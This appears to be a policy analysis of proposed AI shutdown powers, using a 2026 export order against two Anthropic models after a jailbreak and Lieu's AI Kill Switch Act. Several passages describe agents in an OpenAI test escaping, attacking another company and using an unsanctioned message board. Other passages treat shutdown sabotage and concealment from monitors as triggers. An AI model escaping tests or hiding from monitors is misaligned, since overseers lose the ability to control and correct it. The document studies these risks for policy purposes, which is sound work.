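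Even if Anthropic's test results are right, they don't settle whether the order was justified. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguished two standards that officials might apply. The first is whether a model adds much to what an adversary can already do, and by that standard Anthropic's results count heavily against the order. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous capability, regardless of what rival models can do. Hoefer thought there was a serious argument for the second standard, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But that standard could cover nearly every frontier model, and Commerce had not said which one it was using.

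### The legal basis

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this authority before.

The main legal difficulty is that customers use these models over the internet, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law was inadequate.

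Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the government's position plausible. Export rules clearly can cover the weights, but a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem. The rules might also cover some of a model's outputs, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But to justify blocking all foreign access on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point the two sides disputed.

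Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House, including Lieu, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what criteria would decide when the models could return. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists all twelve.

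At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, gave a partial answer. He said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review used for licenses, and that no such review was required or took place, S&P Global (2026) reported. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

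Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, but at least one customer, a legal technology company called Legion with employees in Canada, sued the government over its staff's loss of access.

### The return of the models

On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

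Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

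On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. HSF Kramer cited reports that the administration had asked for a staggered release.

### Arbitrary power or a missing playbook

Thierer of the R Street Institute called the June order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", even though he thought Anthropic had encouraged regulation by talking up the dangers. There were reasons to suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the June order.

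Other facts make simple revenge a less likely explanation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the controls lasted only 18 days, and the administration seems to have sought limits on OpenAI's model too. But the request to OpenAI also gives critics some support, since it suggests that officials had begun to influence releases across the industry without any published rule.

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the critics. A June 2 executive order had invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly created no licensing requirement. Asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't. Within about five weeks, an emergency measure had become a standing threat used to get companies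 to cooperate.

Preparedness advocates blame the lack of a plan. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that in January 2025 the administration had rescinded an order for Commerce to collect developers' safety test results. When a worrying result arrived in 2026, officials had no agreed way to judge it. The recall order also cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had told U.S. national security agencies to make sure no supplier could cut them off in the same way.

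Lieu made a similar argument for his bill. He wrote that Washington had improvised with a trade law and had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The outcome of the dispute supports him. Officials and Anthropic eventually settled on a list of trusted users and a better filter, both much narrower than the original order. They might have started with those measures if they had had an agreed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic and other companies have since begun to draft.

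None of that would have required a new legal power if Anthropic was willing to cooperate. Sacks claims, however, that the company refused to fix the flaw. If he is right, a plan alone would have failed and the government needed some way to compel the company. If Anthropic is right that the flaw was minor and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of it, an agreed procedure for checking such reports could have prevented the episode.

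Advocates also argue that the executive already claims a shutdown power, so Congress can only choose whether to limit it. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute, so it objects more to how the government acted in June than to the power itself.

Lieu's bill, however, would probably not have applied in June. His office presented it as a response to the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents, but the Anthropic case was about misuse. Nobody accused Fable 5 of resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities or pursuing a goal of its own, and it had not caused any deaths or great economic damage. It's hard to see which kind of incident covered by the bill's text the Secretary could have found. A president who wanted to block a model over a jailbreak would still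 have had to use export law. Unless Congress also restricted that use of export controls, the bill would add a second shutdown power without limiting the first.

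## Whether legal limits and shutdown orders would work

Someone who accepts that loss of control could happen may still doubt that Congress can keep officials from using a shutdown power more broadly than it intended, or that a shutdown order would stop the system in time.

In October, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen asked who would use a kill switch, on what, and when. Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to a cabinet secretary, while Anthropic's draft would leave it to a judge. Alex Goryachev noted on his website that the European Commission's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to request measures as strong as withdrawing a model from the EU market.

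Lieu's bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials shut off particular users and uses as well as whole models. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the Secretary thinks might break the law or the company's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should protect customers who had nothing to do with it. But a skeptic who fears political abuse might worry more about this provision than about a full shutdown, because cutting off one unpopular customer would attract much less attention.

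### Expiry dates and votes of Congress

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of congressional veto unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that 51 national emergencies were in effect on November 5. The oldest, concerning Iran, has lasted 47 years.

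Reformers want to reverse the default so that an emergency would end unless Congress voted to continue it. In 2022 the Cato Institute proposed giving the president 20 days before the vote, followed by a new vote every year. The *ARTICLE ONE Act*, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow 30 days. A Democrat and a Republican reintroduced it in August, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, 2026). As Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act* explains, the bill would prohibit filibusters and let any member force a vote, so a few opponents couldn't end a justified emergency by delaying the vote.

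Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, and Joshua Braver proposed a shorter limit for presidents in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). They would let an emergency last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, EconoTimes reported.

Limiting one statute achieves little if officials can get the same result under another. None of these limits would have applied to the June controls on Anthropic's models, because the Commerce Department acted under export law, which doesn't require the president to declare an emergency. Even if they had applied, only Somin and Braver's limit was short enough to end the controls before the 18 days they lasted. The Cato Institute had pointed out a similar gap in an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, which exempted the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 sanctions law used in over 90%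 of modern emergency declarations.

Any expiry date for shutdown orders would therefore have to be in the AI law itself, like the FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days. A vote of Congress could then make sense for an order meant to last for months. For a short order, a vote would work badly and a judge could decide better, because members would have only days to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence about one company's product while that company and its competitors lobbied them.

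### Court review and the problem of speed

A judge who defers to the executive mostly asks whether the official had a plausible reason for acting. Braver and Somin want "strong, nondeferential judicial review" instead, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. Somin would have courts applying the 1977 sanctions law examine whether the threat really is "unusual and extraordinary". A Lawfare analysis also concluded that courts may need to look harder at emergency claims to prevent bad-faith use.

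This kind of review might well have worked in June. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and a court-appointed expert could have checked Anthropic's claim that other public models had the same abilities. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (2026) criticized the lack of a published threshold, technical finding or independent review. Rozenshtein reported that, days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Such an assessment would also give a judge concrete findings to review.

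Review helps much less if it comes late. In November 2001, the government used the 1977 law to close Garad Jama's money-transfer business in Minneapolis and freeze his bank accounts, leaving him unable to buy groceries. The government removed him from its list for lack of evidence, but only after nine months and a lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) concludes that presidents lose little by overreaching, because their declarations take effect at once and courts move slowly.

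Preparedness advocates can reply that review before a shutdown order might be too slow, because no court could hold a meaningful hearing in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to verify an alert. OpenAI described that limit to Congress in September and said it is building toward fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, according to Alex Goryachev.

But a cabinet secretary couldn't do much in half an hour either, especially since Lieu's bill requires the secretary to consult other officials first. In an emergency that short, the company has to act alone, with measures it has already prepared. A government order matters mainly when the company and officials disagree, and disagreements usually last longer. In June, according to Sacks, officials approached Anthropic before they turned to export law, and they could probably have called a judge in the meantime.

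The need for speed justifies acting before a full hearing, but it doesn't justify letting an order continue indefinitely unless the company gets it lifted, which Lieu's bill allows. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, compared the power to government recalls of contaminated food, but food law has a faster check than his bill. The Food and Drug Administration must first give the company a chance to act voluntarily. If it then orders the company to stop distributing the food, it must offer a hearing within two days.

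A shutdown law could let an order take effect immediately and lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it. A company could still lose a week of business to a mistaken order. A judge might also let a justified order lapse because the government couldn't assemble its evidence in time, though officials could reduce that risk by lining up technical experts beforehand.

### The triggers applied to June and July

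The table below applies the AI Kill Switch Act's four kinds of covered incident and its exclusion for testing to the publicly known facts of the June order and the July break-in.

| Provision | June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | July: the Hugging Face break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction | No | No known instance |
| Unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No | Not on the known facts |
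| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Arguable, because the agents used an unsanctioned message board |
| Pursuit of a goal the developer or operator did not intend | Arguable, if a jailbreak counts | Yes |
| Exclusion for testing | Probably applies | Disputed |

In the June case, the government's best argument would be that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that acts against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", and Fable 5 had written exploit code that its safeguards should have prevented. The bill does not require the unintended goal to be the model's own.

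A court would probably resist this reading, since it would turn every serious jailbreak into loss of control. The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. Amazon's researchers seem to have found the jailbreak by testing the model's safeguards, which is close to what the bill means by red-teaming. Officials also worried about what foreign militaries might later do with the models, which isn't an incident that has already occurred.

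The July break-in fits the definition of loss of control much better, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company. But the definition excludes testing, and it is arguable whether the test ended when the agents got out. The wording helps OpenAI somewhat, because the bill requires a controlled environment for red-teaming but doesn't define "other structured testing".

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* takes OpenAI's side of this question and criticizes the bill for excluding the events that prompted it. Lieu evidently disagrees, since the break-in is the main example in his article, and he describes the model as having broken out of its test. His reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the Secretary couldn't rely on a court to defer to it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what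 an ambiguous statute means. Congress could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

Even if the break-in qualified, the Secretary could have ordered only a proportionate response. It would have been easy to justify suspending similar evaluations until OpenAI could isolate them properly, but much harder to justify shutting down the company's public models, because the agents had escaped from an internal test.

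Because the Act doesn't mention export law, the Commerce Department could send another "is informed" letter even after the Act passed. A company might then argue that Congress had replaced such letters with a specific procedure for shutting down models. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, proposes a rule of interpretation called "authority-matching" that could support this argument. Under this rule, courts would presume that a broad emergency statute grants no new power over a matter that a more specific statute ordinarily covers.

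That argument would be strongest in a case like July's, where the new Act plausibly applied. It would be weak in a case like June's, because the Act doesn't seem to cover jailbreaks, so a court would have no specific statute to prefer. A court might also decide that export law isn't an emergency statute. If Congress wants shutdown orders to follow one procedure, it should say so in the bill.

### Whether a mandated switch weakens security

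*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandated switch wouldn't fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. The article instead favors rigorous testing, systems designed to be secure from the start, and resilience.

The CyberScoop commentary warns that if banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, anyone who gains control of a switch for those agents can disrupt all of them. It compares this to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorized people exploit it.

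The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it sounds. Even by the commentary's own account, the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. More importantly, the Clipper Chip gave the government a way into other people's communications, whereas Lieu's bill would require a company to be able to stop its own model and to do so when ordered. The bill doesn't require giving the government direct control of the switch. Anthropic could already do what the bill requires, since it took both models offline within hours in June.

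A required switch could be more dangerous than a voluntary one. CISA would write the technical rules, and if those rules made every company build the same mechanism, one flaw could affect all of them. Graduated measures would also require more controls, and companies would have to protect each one from intruders. These risks are good reasons to forbid standardized remote access and to test the controls regularly, but weaker reasons to let a company run a powerful model that it has no reliable way to stop.

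Skeptics have a stronger case when they worry about the switch being used as intended, since the June shutdown cut off allied governments without any hacking. The CyberScoop commentary predicts that foreign governments will avoid American agents if Washington can have them switched off. Lieu's bill directs CISA to consider moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This would limit the damage, but CISA wouldn't have to require it.

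Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to throttle or shut off their most powerful systems. This is good evidence that voters support the technical requirement, but it doesn't show how many of those supporters would also let a cabinet secretary order companies to do so without a judge's approval.

### Whether officials could carry out an order

No single switch could stop every advanced AI system, because such a system runs on many computers at once. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they need, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported. These methods depend on the company's cooperation. If it refused or couldn't act, officials might consider cutting the electricity.

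*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. If private firms wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting data centers off from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop", partly because they have backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connections.

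The finding concerns a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, so the law matters most in less extreme cases. Colgan and colleagues also concluded that current proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out the decision.

Their own example shows how this could defeat an order under Lieu's bill. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data center. The system begins breaking into other organizations, including hospitals and utilities. The original developer is probably large enough for the bill to cover, but it has no operational control over the firm's version. The firm has that control but may well fall below the bill's threshold of $500 million in revenue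 from such technology. The bill also doesn't give the Secretary authority over the data center's owner or the electric utility as such.

If a company covered by the bill defied an order, the Secretary could fine it or ask the Attorney General to sue in federal district court. Neither step would physically stop a model. The threat of fines would probably persuade most companies to comply, but it wouldn't help if a company wanted to comply and couldn't.

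A skeptic can reasonably treat this as a reason to drop the power. Shutdown orders work best against a company that obeys the law and controls its own model, as Anthropic did in June, but officials could also most easily pressure such a company for political reasons. In a real loss-of-control emergency, the company may want the system stopped as much as the government does, and an order adds little if nobody knows how to carry it out.

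Preparedness advocates can use the same finding to argue for planning. Officials could work out now which court would hear an emergency request, what evidence it would need, and whom to call at each data center and utility. They could find out which hospitals or water systems would lose service, and arrange substitutes. None of this requires a new power, and a prepared request and a current list of contacts would speed up ordinary court orders too.

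These preparations could greatly affect the value of the illustrative shutdown power described earlier, which would prevent $80 billion in damage and break even at a yearly probability of 2.5%. If officials could carry out only one in four justified orders, the expected benefit would fall to $20 billion and the break-even probability would rise to 10%. If planning let them carry out three in four, the break-even probability would fall to about 3.3%.

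A skeptic who thinks shutdown orders would usually fail has a strong case today against granting the power to issue them. Good planning would weaken that case, but it could also make wrongful orders easier to carry out and therefore more harmful. A skeptic might support planning only if Congress first set an expiry date, required prompt review by a judge and closed the export-control route.
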